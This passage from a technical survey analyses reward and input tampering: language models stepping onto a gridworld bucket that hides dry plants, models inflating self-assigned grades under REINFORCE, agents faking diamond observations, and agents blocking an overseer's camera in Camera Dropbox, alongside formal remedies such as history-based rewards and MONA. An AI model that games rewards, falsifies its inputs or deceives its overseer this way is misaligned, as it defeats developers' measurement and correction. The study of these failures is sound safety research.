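However, these theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. That assumption fails in the tomato garden, because the bucket hides dry plants from the agent as well as from the reward function. Decoupling is still promising there, since the agent can see its own position and could learn from outside readings that standing on the bucket is worth little. But the theorems do not cover this case. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and agents that build their own delusion boxes as open questions. Leike and colleagues expect that altered observations could remain a problem even for an agent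 with plenty of training in what its designers want.

### Language models in the same garden

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps across five random seeds. At each step, the prompt showed the current grid and the last four observations and actions. It identified the agent as the letter A and listed the four possible moves, but gave no goal or reward. Çağatan and Zhao wanted to keep the models from recognising a well-known test and imitating safe behaviour.

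| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward | Estimated steps on the bucket, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The hidden reward is the garden's performance measure. The last column is an estimate that assumes the payoffs in DeepMind's code. The two rewards are always equal when the agent is off the bucket, so the whole gap between them must arise on it, at about 0.49 per step for these models. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's averages for the two rewards were equal for every seed, so it never stepped on the bucket.

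The hidden scores are all low. An agent that watered nothing would still score about 2.8, because eight plants start out wet and take time to dry. The 18-step circuit would score about 8. GPT-5-mini therefore achieved little more than an idle agent would. (With a 3% chance of drying, the idle agent would score about 4.0, more than three of the four models did, so the experiment evidently used the 5% in the code.)

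Çağatan and Zhao compare the scores with approximate maximums of 15 for the hidden reward and 55 for the observed reward, which they infer from the 2017 paper. But those maximums fit 100-step episodes. In 50 steps, an agent can get at most 28 from the bucket, so GPT-5-mini collected nearly half of the available observed reward, rather than the quarter that the comparison suggests.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as consistent with exploitation of the bucket, but it could also have arisen because the models did not know what they were supposed to do. The models had no training in the garden, and their prompts never mentioned the reward. A model may have inferred from the letters on the grid that tomatoes mattered and that the bucket made them look better. It may also have treated the letter O, which marks the bucket, as a goal and walked there. The bucket cell has walls on three sides,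 so a model that arrived by mistake would stay there unless it moved down.

There is evidence of such a mistake in another world of the suite, where one cell may shut the agent down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well there because it misread the letter I as an item to collect and walked straight into that cell. GPT-5-mini's score in the garden also doesn't look like the result of a deliberate attempt to maximise reward. The bucket is never more than ten moves away, so an agent that went straight there and stayed would collect a reward of about 23 or more. GPT-5-mini collected 13.26. Stepping on and off the bucket on alternate moves would produce roughly that figure, and GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells in the boat race, another world in the suite.

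Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal, but only in the boat race. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise round a track, but it earns reward whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect reward by going back and forth over one tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal. Stating the goal therefore closed 54% of the gap between the two models' scores, which suggests that not knowing the goal explains much of the failure, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that it is not the main problem. The boat race also has no false readings, so the agent is gaming a badly written reward rather than tampering.

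The garden experiment did not include the same test, so its scores show that three of the four models spent time where their observations were false, but not why. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's zero on the bucket also does not show that it would refuse to tamper, because it may never have had a reason to go there.

### What a longer history did for the policy

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward in four worlds, which did not include the garden. Two of the four, the boat race and Absent Supervisor, have a hidden reward that differs from the observed one. The observed reward clearly shaped the models' behaviour. Before training, they scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training in the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0, because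 they had learned to go back and forth over a tile.

Çağatan and Zhao tested a longer history in Absent Supervisor, a world where a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile on which the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The designer wants the agent to take the long way every time. They extended the history in the prompt from 2 steps to 10 and added instructions that encouraged exploration, hoping the model would notice exploitative patterns in its own behaviour. The model explored more at first but converged on the same unsafe shortcut.

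That result concerns history-based policies. The reward function did not receive the longer history and still rewarded the shortcut, so an agent with a better memory had no reason to avoid it. The grid also shows whether the supervisor is present, so the agent had no hidden fact to recover from memory. A history-based reward could have treated the same sequence of steps differently, but this experiment did not include one.

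### Why tampering wins when it is always available

In the garden, the agent has to walk to the bucket. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider a simpler case in which the agent can tamper at any moment. "Wireheading" is their term for such tampering. They use a POMDP whose implemented reward depends only on the latest observation and lies between 0 and 1. Their lemma has three assumptions:

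- One action, the tampering action, always produces an observation worth 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every honest action produces an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

The lemma states that tampering is then better than any honest action, in every state and for every discount factor γ below 1. To prove it, first consider an agent that tampers at every step. Its total discounted reward is

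1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can do better, since 1 is the highest possible reward at each step. Now suppose the agent takes one honest action and then does whatever is best. It receives at most r at first. From the next step onwards it can receive at most 1/(1 − γ), which counts for γ/(1 − γ) today. The difference is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r,

because 1/(1 − γ) is the same as 1 + γ/(1 − γ).

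The agent gives up at least 1 − r in reward each time it takes an honest step. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent gives up at least 0.2 by being honest for one step and a discounted total of at least 2 by being honest forever. The proof doesn't limit the agent's memory, so the lemma also holds for policies that use the full history. A reward that uses the full history, however, could violate the first assumption, that a perfect reading earns 1 whatever came before it.

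The garden satisfies some of these assumptions. If the rewards are divided by 0.56, the bucket gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most 0.46, so the reward for honest work has a clear limit. But the third assumption fails, because the agent can get the perfect reading only at the bucket's cell, which may be ten moves away. An agent in the far corner with five steps left can't reach the bucket in time, so it should keep watering.

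A weaker conclusion does survive. Suppose the bucket is d moves away and the task never ends. Walking there and staying earns at least γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ), while watering forever earns at most r/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better whenever

γᵈ⁻¹ > r.

Leike and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. At a distance of ten moves, the left-hand side is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, well above 0.46, so the agent still gains by tampering despite the delay. The inequality would fail at that distance only for a discount factor below about 0.92. Without discounting, an agent that starts in the far corner and heads for the bucket is ahead by step 17, even if the honest agent somehow keeps all 13 plants wet throughout.

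Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world. Walking to the bucket meets this definition, since the false view depends on the agent's position, which is part of the state. The definition therefore excludes writing the reading directly but not moving to a place where the reading is false, even though the designer would object to both.

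### A model that grades its own answers

In the self-grading experiment, a language model can write its own reading. In each round, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer y and then gives that answer a grade g between 0 and 1. If the reward is simply g, the model can always earn the maximum by giving a grade of 1, even when the answer is nonsense. An honest grade would match the quality of the answer, so it would average less than 1 unless every answer were perfect.

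Africa and Ting treat this as interference with the observation channel, and so as input tampering. The program that turns the grade into a reward does stay intact. But one could also regard the model as the evaluator and its answer as the input. Training it to give every answer full marks would then change the implemented reward function. The two kinds of tampering are hard to distinguish when the same network does the task and the scoring.

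The experiment compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true quality of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | The true quality of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the model's grade affects its reward. "Honest" describes the source of the reward, as nothing in that condition makes the model grade honestly.

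Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarising news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary may use different words, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the summaries were wrong.

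Training used REINFORCE and ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples of each task. REINFORCE makes an output more likely if its reward is above a running average of earlier rewards. The update covers both the answer and the grade, so in the Selfgrade condition, giving a poor answer a high grade can make both more likely.

The clearest result was for Llama-3.1-8B on summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model started with some ability to summarise but mostly stopped doing the task in the Selfgrade condition, which the lemma allows because the answer no longer affected the reward.

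Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Rewarding the model for its grade therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Africa and Ting attribute the rest, which was present without that reward, to overconfidence. Some of it may come from the scale, because a model could reasonably grade a decent summary 0.75 when its ROUGE score is 0.20. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

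In the Selfgrade condition, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make tampering more attractive because the model expects less from honest work. A simpler explanation may be that the grade is close to 1 on every task. Inflation would then be about 1 minus accuracy, and so would be small on tasks the model does well. In that case, inflation could be 0.20 even if the grade didn't depend on the answer at all.

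Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This is probably because the model could already do much of the arithmetic and 500 rounds of training did not remove that ability. Africa and Ting instead take the result as a sign that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up, but in this condition the reward is the grade alone, so a correct answer adds nothing to it.

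The Honest condition prevents reward inflation because it rewards the answer instead of the grade. In a causal influence diagram, this removes the arrow from the grade to the reward, so a false grade can't raise the model's reward. The grades themselves can still be unreliable under this condition, and on summaries they were inflated by 0.55. The condition also requires an independent measure of the answer's quality. The datasets supplied one here, but developers often use self-evaluation because they have no such measure. The experiment identifies the cause of the inflation but doesn't give those developers another source of reward.

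The Honest condition also uses a different kind of decoupling from the 2017 theorem. In the theorem, the agent compares readings of the same reward from several places and works out which are false. In the Honest condition, the designer already has the correct reward and doesn't use the model's reading.

The study tested only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three short tasks, with a very simple way to tamper. Larger models might resist inflating their grades or might do it less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate grades that bring no reward in training, if it expected them to affect whether people trust or deploy it. Removing one arrow from the diagram would not remove that incentive, and their experiment was not designed to detect it.

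## Rocks and diamonds with fake pictures: a formal model of input tampering

In the tomato garden, the false view lasted only while the agent stood on the bucket, and in the self-grading experiment, the model wrote a new false reading every time. Everitt and colleagues propose a formal model that covers both cases by treating the observation channel as a variable that the agent's actions can change. They call it a POMDP with modifiable RF-inputs, and their example is an agent that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

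### The observation channel as a variable

As in any POMDP, the world has a state Sₜ that nobody sees directly. At step t, the agent and the reward function receive the observation

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

The parameter Θᴼₜ describes how task-relevant features of the state appear in the observation. For a camera, one value might represent a clean lens and another a lens with a picture over part of it. The next value depends on the current value, the state and the agent's action, so a picture stays on the lens until something removes it.

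The reward function turns the observations into a reward and may use the whole history. Its parameter Θᴿ specifies which reward function is in force. The designer hopes the agent will raise its reward by changing Sₜ. Changing Θᴼₜ may be input tampering, and changing Θᴿ may be reward-function tampering.

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme case because their agent can set the channel to any value it can write a program to produce. In this model, the environment determines which values the agent can reach and how long that takes. We can therefore compare how long tampering takes with how long the task takes.

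### What counts as the intended range

In this notation, the agent tampers when it pushes Θᴼ outside its intended range. That range has to concern task-relevant features, not the full state. Suppose the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, which now includes the photograph. If Θᴼ described how the image depends on the full state, its value would be unchanged and this would not count as tampering. The change appears only in the relation between the image and a task-relevant feature, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area, because the image no longer depends on that number.

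Everitt and colleagues define this relation, "somewhat loosely" in their words, by how the input would change if someone changed a task-relevant feature one step earlier. If someone placed a real diamond in the goal area, it would appear in the image when the lens is clear, but the image would stay the same when the photograph blocks the view. The image would also stay the same if the camera were pointing at the opposite wall. The test detects that the relation is different, but the designer still has to decide which differences are acceptable.

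Some cases are hard to classify as input tampering or ordinary behavior. A robot might always look at the goal area from the one angle where a pillar hides a rock. It has only made permitted movements and attached nothing to its lens, but its reward function gets no more information about the rock than if the robot had covered it with a picture.

The designer cannot make this decision from the system's behaviour alone. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines a person who presses a button when an AI system seems to be behaving well. The system's reward depends only on the button, and it tricks the person into pressing it. This looks like tampering. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave them alone, the same software is doing what its developers want. Armstrong concludes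 that wireheading exists only relative to a desired goal.

A designer therefore has to specify the intended range, as well as the reward function, and can get either wrong. Specifying the range is easy in a gridworld, because its designer can stipulate that no fake picture belongs in the view.

### Four visible tiles

In the example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The designer wants the diamond in the goal area. The agent can see only four tiles, above and to its right, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area.

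Two special cells alter what the agent sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

The honest solution is short. The agent takes one step up and one to the right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then stands still. It earns 1 at every later step, so over m steps its return is

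m − 2.

The agent can earn more by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, where it appears to see a diamond on every tile. If this preparation takes k steps, its return is

4(m − k).

Tampering pays when 4(m − k) > m − 2, which rearranges to

m > (4k − 2)/3.

Everitt and colleagues don't specify k, so any value is an assumption. If every step spent on the special cell adds a fake, k = 10 fits their map, with two steps to reach the cell, three more to fill the rest of the view, and five to walk to the goal area. The threshold is then 12⅔, so tampering is worthwhile when m is at least 13.

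| Steps m | Return for honest work | Return for tampering, if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 48 | 160 |
| 100 | 98 | 360 |

If the agent has to leave the cell and come back for each new fake, k rises to 13 and the threshold to 17 steps. In general, each extra step of preparation raises the threshold by four thirds of a step. Slowing tampering down therefore protects short tasks but does little for long ones. The same holds for an endless task with a discount factor γ. With k = 10, tampering is worthwhile when 4γ⁸ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.84.

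A designer who knew the full state would give the tampering agent no reward if it left the real diamond where it was. After tampering, the agent has no reason to fetch that diamond. Its view already shows four diamonds, the most it can hold, so a real one could not raise its reward.

### From action to reward, and what "may" leaves open

In the causal influence diagram for this model, two chains connect an action with the reward at the next step:

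A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The agent follows the upper chain when it pushes the diamond into view and the lower chain when it steps on the special cell. In the lower chain, the action changes the channel, the channel puts a diamond into the observation, and the reward function counts that diamond. In the gridworld, the reward comes a few steps later, once the goal area is in view, but through the same chain.

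Everitt and colleagues conclude from the lower chain that a standard reinforcement learner "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its RF-inputs". The "may" is needed, as with any such diagram, because the chain doesn't guarantee that the agent gains by tampering. The gridworld has the lower chain whether the task lasts 12 steps or 13, but the agent gains by tampering only when it lasts 13.

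Visiting the cell with the fake rocks also pushes Θᴼ outside the intended range, so it is tampering by the definition. The agent can tamper in this way but has no reason to, because the reward function counts diamonds and a fake rock only takes up space in the view.

A condition on the payoffs would make tampering certain rather than just possible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a POMDP with an action called REWIRE, which fixes every later reward at a value r̄ higher than any genuine reward. REWIRE then has a higher expected value than every other action at every belief state, so an optimal agent takes it whenever it can. Africa and Ting's lemma has a similar conclusion, but this result focuses on beliefs. Uncertainty about the hidden state doesn't make the agent less inclined to tamper, because r̄ is higher than any genuine reward it could get in any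 state it considers possible.

The gridworld meets the condition on size, since four fake diamonds are worth more than the single real one, but no action delivers that higher reward immediately. With 12 steps left, the agent should fetch the real diamond, because preparing to tamper would use up most of its time. If four real diamonds lay next to the goal area, the agent could also earn 4 per step without tampering, so it would choose whichever route was quicker.

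### Who sees what

So far the agent and the reward function have shared one observation. Everitt and colleagues assume this to keep the notation simple, but they point out that it affects the result, because an agent that falsifies the shared observation also deceives itself. The diagram also shows this drawback as a path from the observation to the agent's next action, which gives the agent a reason to keep the observation informative.

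In the gridworld, an agent with four fake diamonds in view can't see what is on those tiles, but it still has to walk to the goal area. If it knows the map, it loses nothing. If rocks may be in the way, so that it reaches the goal area with probability q and earns nothing otherwise, tampering yields an average reward of 4q(m − 10). In a task of 13 steps, q would have to exceed 0.92 for tampering to yield more than honest work. In a task of 50 steps, tampering yields 160q and honest work yields 48, so tampering is better when q exceeds 0.3. Self-deception can therefore reduce the agent's reward, but the loss is smallest relative to the gain in long tasks, where tampering is most attractive.

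If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without losing its own view, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper than when the two share an observation. Sharing has a drawback for the designer, though, because the reward function then gets no more information than the agent does.

Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in *MONA* (2025) based on an earlier toy model of Armstrong's, has such a separate camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push more than one box into the hole. The original agent plans by value iteration over the states of the grid, so it loses no information when it blocks the camera.

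*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a 4 × 4 version with a limit of 50 steps, so the time penalty never exceeds 0.50. An agent that scores twice ends with at least 1.50, and one that scores once ends with less than 1, so blocking the camera is worthwhile whenever there is time to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% in this world. Blocking the camera affects the reward through the observation, because the false view keeps the episode going, even though the camera doesn't supply the reward value itself.

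Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the rate was 0.0%. A MONA agent looks only a few steps ahead and maximises an overseer's approval of its actions, and the overseer takes long-term consequences into account. Pushing a box in front of the camera brings no reward until the second box goes in. An agent with a short horizon gets no credit for that later reward, so it has no reason to push the box there unless the overseer approves.

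Preventing tampering then depends on the overseer. The 0.0% result came from using an oracle, an approval function that has access to the correct actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* also describes a conjecture that MONA would become more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depended more on the outcomes the agent achieves. An overseer who relied on the blocked camera to judge those outcomes could be deceived in the same way.

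### A program can be queried, a camera cannot

Everitt and colleagues use a variant of the same gridworld for reward-function tampering. The agent sees the whole grid, and two parameters on the board determine how much a rock and a diamond in the goal area are worth. Each parameter switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. Both start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. Visiting a tile that represents the user corrects them. A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

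One remedy is Everitt and Hutter's alternative agent, which evaluates imagined futures with its present reward function. If the agent foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always act on its present function, it neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

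The remedy depends on the agent being able to run the reward function on any imagined input, any number of times. This is usually possible because the reward function is a program on a nearby computer that takes a string of bits and returns a number.

In principle, the same method could stop input tampering. The agent would imagine a future state and compute how it would look through its current observation channel, O(S_future; Θᴼ_now). If the lens is clear now, an agent imagining itself at the goal area without the real diamond would see no diamonds, so the tampering plan would be worth 0, while the honest plan would be worth m − 2. This would work only if the lens started clear, because an agent that already had four pictures on its lens would see four diamonds in every future.

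Everitt and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper why they don't recommend this. The channel takes a state of the world as its input, and nobody can feed an imagined world into a camera. The designer would therefore have to specify how every relevant state appears in the image, a relation that is usually very complex and outside the designer's control. In a gridworld, this relation takes only a few lines of code, so success there would reveal little about whether the approach works for a robot. They turn instead to rewards computed from the whole history or from the agent's beliefs, neither of which requires the designer to specify the channel.

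### When the history also selects the reward function

In the rocks-and-diamonds world with fake pictures, the reward function stays the same and the agent falsifies its input. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that doesn't yet know which reward function is correct and has to learn this while it acts. Their formalism gives the history two jobs. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history hₙ, and a learning process ρ uses the same history to determine how probable it is that R is the correct one. The agent maximises the expected value of

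Rᵨ(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ).

Rᵨ is a history-based reward, so it can depend on everything the agent has seen and done. It can still encourage manipulation, as the main example shows. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does better by asking the mother. Even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child gets 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father.

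Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's policy changes which reward function it can expect to learn. They call a process uninfluenceable if the environment settles the correct reward function and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ).

Here μ is a possible environment, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and η is a fixed rule that connects environments with reward functions. If the parents are certain to agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, since either parent reveals the same fact.

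Some processes are unriggable but can still be influenced. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the expected result. But in a world where the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, suggests an analogy with treatment effects, in which unriggability resembles an average effect of zero and uninfluenceability resembles an effect of zero in each individual case.

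The difference affects what the agent should do. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

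Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning on a 4 × 3 grid containing a mother, a father, a pile of money worth a reward of 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step gave a reward of −0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent assigned each career a probability of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function was based on what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

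| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent learns to do | Return by its own count | Correct return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

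In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it can already predict, because only an answer in its history counts. In the second row, it can again predict the answer, but it avoids both parents because hearing "doctor" would mean it no longer got credit for half the value of the money.

Armstrong finds this formalism informally equivalent to the 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's model for agents that learn a reward function from a user. Their model splits each observation into data, which carry information about the user's reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. Armstrong's ρ corresponds to the rule that infers a reward function from the data, and his environment μ corresponds to their environment together with the user's true reward function.

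That equivalence covers manipulation of the feedback, which belongs with reward-function tampering. It doesn't cover the fake diamonds, because Armstrong's formalism has no variable like Θᴼ. The environment μ only gives the probability of each observation after each history and action, so a fake diamond is just another possible observation, and nothing marks it as false. By contrast, the child who asks the convenient parent gets a genuine answer.

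We can write the fake-picture world in Armstrong's terms by letting ρ give probability 1, after every history, to the reward function that counts diamonds in the latest view. This process is uninfluenceable because no action changes which reward function the agent learns. With k = 10 and at least 13 steps, the agent still collects its four fake diamonds. The counterfactual method would not prevent this either, because the reward function would have been the same under any other policy.

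## Rewards computed from the whole history

In the world with fake pictures, the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view, where a fake diamond looks like a real one. The full history also includes the agent's steps to the special cell, so a reward function that takes the history as input can use those steps to withhold the reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a suitable policy for the task exists, but the reward function their argument produces is of little practical use.

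### A reward for following one policy

Everitt and colleagues claim that for any task that some deterministic history-based policy performs reliably, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the input-tampering problem (Claim 7).

To prove it, call the policy π*. After any history, π* prescribes exactly one action, so anyone who has the record can check every step the agent took. Let the reward be

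Rₜ = 1 if Aₖ = π*(O₁, A₁, …, Oₖ) for every k up to t, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π* receives a reward of 1 at every step, or m over an episode of m steps, and no policy can receive more. If another policy has probability p of first departing from π* at step j, it receives no reward from step j onwards in those episodes, so its expected return is at least p(m − j + 1) below m. Every optimal policy therefore acts as π* does in every history that can arise, and performs the task just as reliably.

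In rocks and diamonds, the optimal policy π* is to go up, go right and then stop. When the reward is computed from the whole history, an agent that does this earns 50 over 50 steps, while one that goes up and right but then leaves to collect fake diamonds earns 2. When the reward depended on the latest observation instead, collecting fake diamonds earned 160 and working without them earned 48.

The policy has to be deterministic because a record shows only what the agent did, not what it might have done. If π* chose at random between two routes, an agent that always took the left one would leave a record that π* could also have produced. This is harmless if either route will do, but not if the task is to patrol a building unpredictably. For most tasks the requirement is only a minor restriction, since the policy can use its memory. In Cifuentes's world with two states that look alike, no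 deterministic Markovian policy reaches the goal, but a deterministic policy that remembers its last action can reach it by alternating between the two actions.

The policy has to be reliable because the agent is rewarded for its actions regardless of their results. In the earlier example, a robot passes a sign before it enters one of two identical rooms. If someone removes the sign, even the best policy chooses the wrong room half the time. A robot rewarded for following that policy would have no reason to tamper, but it would receive full reward even when it entered the wrong room. Everitt and colleagues call the existence of a reliable policy a weak assumption, though not a trivial one. In a random or unknown environment, a reliable policy typically requires observations that carry some information about the task.

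They trace the idea to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, who propose training a reward model on a user's feedback and then an agent on the model's output. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and suppose the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. If H is not empty, they argue, an optimal policy for this reward will produce behaviour from H with probability 1.

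H can contain the histories of many different policies, so this reward leaves the agent more freedom than Claim 7 does. But in a world with chance events, a non-empty H isn't enough. If a jammed door stops one delivery in ten, H contains the successful deliveries, but no policy can guarantee one. Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a reliable policy.

They also give the main objection to their own construction, which is that a designer who could write π* into a reward function could more easily install π* in the agent. Reinforcement learning is useful because the agent can find solutions its designer doesn't know. Leike and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A reward for matching an expert's policy would have given that move no reward.

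A designer therefore needs a reward function that recognises a completed task, however the agent completed it. The proof with H assumes such a function but doesn't show how to get one. In practice, a reward model has to be large enough to represent H, learn it from a feasible amount of feedback and generalise correctly to new histories. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which a reward model failed to do this. When researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it, the model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

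### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

History-based rewards have a second use, unrelated to false observations. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, even one that depends on the true state. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they find an environment and a task that no Markovian reward function can express.

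In one example with two states and two actions, the two acceptable policies are those that use a different action in each state. If a Markovian reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. The two policies that use the same action everywhere are therefore also optimal, although they are unacceptable. A history-based reward can rule them out by dropping to zero once the agent has used the same action in both states.

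Abel and colleagues also give the example of a task in which the agent must always move in the same direction across a grid, where the state is the agent's position. A reward function that takes the history as input can reward every later move that repeats the first. But some tasks remain inexpressible even with the full history. In another of their examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so no history-based reward can distinguish them.

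These cases are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets could not be expressed with a Markovian reward in nearly every setting they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for when such rewards can express tasks in three classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk.

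Input tampering is a different problem, because a Markovian reward that depended on the true state could handle the fake pictures by counting the real diamonds. The reward function in that world needs the history because it cannot access the state.

### Paying for what the record makes probable

A more useful reward than the one in Claim 7 would leave the choice of policy to the agent and estimate how well the task is going. Let R*ₜ be the intended reward at step t, which depends on the hidden state, and let hₜ be the history O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ. The hidden state here includes the condition of the observation channel. The implemented reward function pays

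R(hₜ) = E[R*ₜ | hₜ],

the average intended reward over all the states that could lie behind the record, weighted by their probabilities.

If those probabilities depended on the agent's policy, the designer would have to know the policy before setting the reward. To check whether they do, write the joint probability of a sequence of hidden states and a record as a product of two factors:

Pr(s₁, …, sₜ, hₜ) = W(s₁, …, sₜ, hₜ) · π(A₁ | O₁) · π(A₂ | O₁, A₁, O₂) · …

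W contains the environment's probabilities, which describe how states follow from actions and how observations follow from states. The remaining terms come from the policy. If the policy uses only the history, those terms are the same for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced that history. Bayes' rule divides the joint probability by its sum over all such sequences, so the policy terms cancel. A given history therefore implies the same distribution over hidden states whichever such policy produced it. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves a similar lemma, that the distribution of the state given past observations and actions does not depend on the control strategy.

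The rest follows from the law of total expectation. For any policy π,

E_π[R(hₜ)] = Σₕ Pr_π(h) · E[R*ₜ | h] = E_π[R*ₜ].

Summing the rewards over all steps, with or without discounting, shows that every policy, including one that tampers, has the same expected return in observed reward as in intended reward. So an agent can gain by tampering only if that also raises the intended reward. This holds if the reward function uses a correct model of the world, including the observation channel, and the agent's policy uses only the history that the reward function receives.

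Everitt and Hutter use the same construction to define alignment. The designer's utility applies to states of the world, and the agent's applies to histories of actions and observations, so the two cannot be compared directly. Everitt and Hutter "type cast" the designer's utility by replacing it with its expected value given the history. They define misalignment as the average absolute gap between this and the agent's utility, and prove that

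designer's expected utility ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment.

If the agent's utility averages 10 and the gap averages 2, the designer's utility averages at least 8. An agent whose utility adds up the expected intended rewards has no gap. However, the average gap covers only the histories that the agent's behaviour produces. A reward function can match the type-cast utility whenever the agent is honest and differ greatly from it after tampering, so a small gap in tests with an honest agent is weak evidence that the gap would be small for one that tampers. Everitt and Hutter also warn that a reward function may lack a good model for inferring the state.

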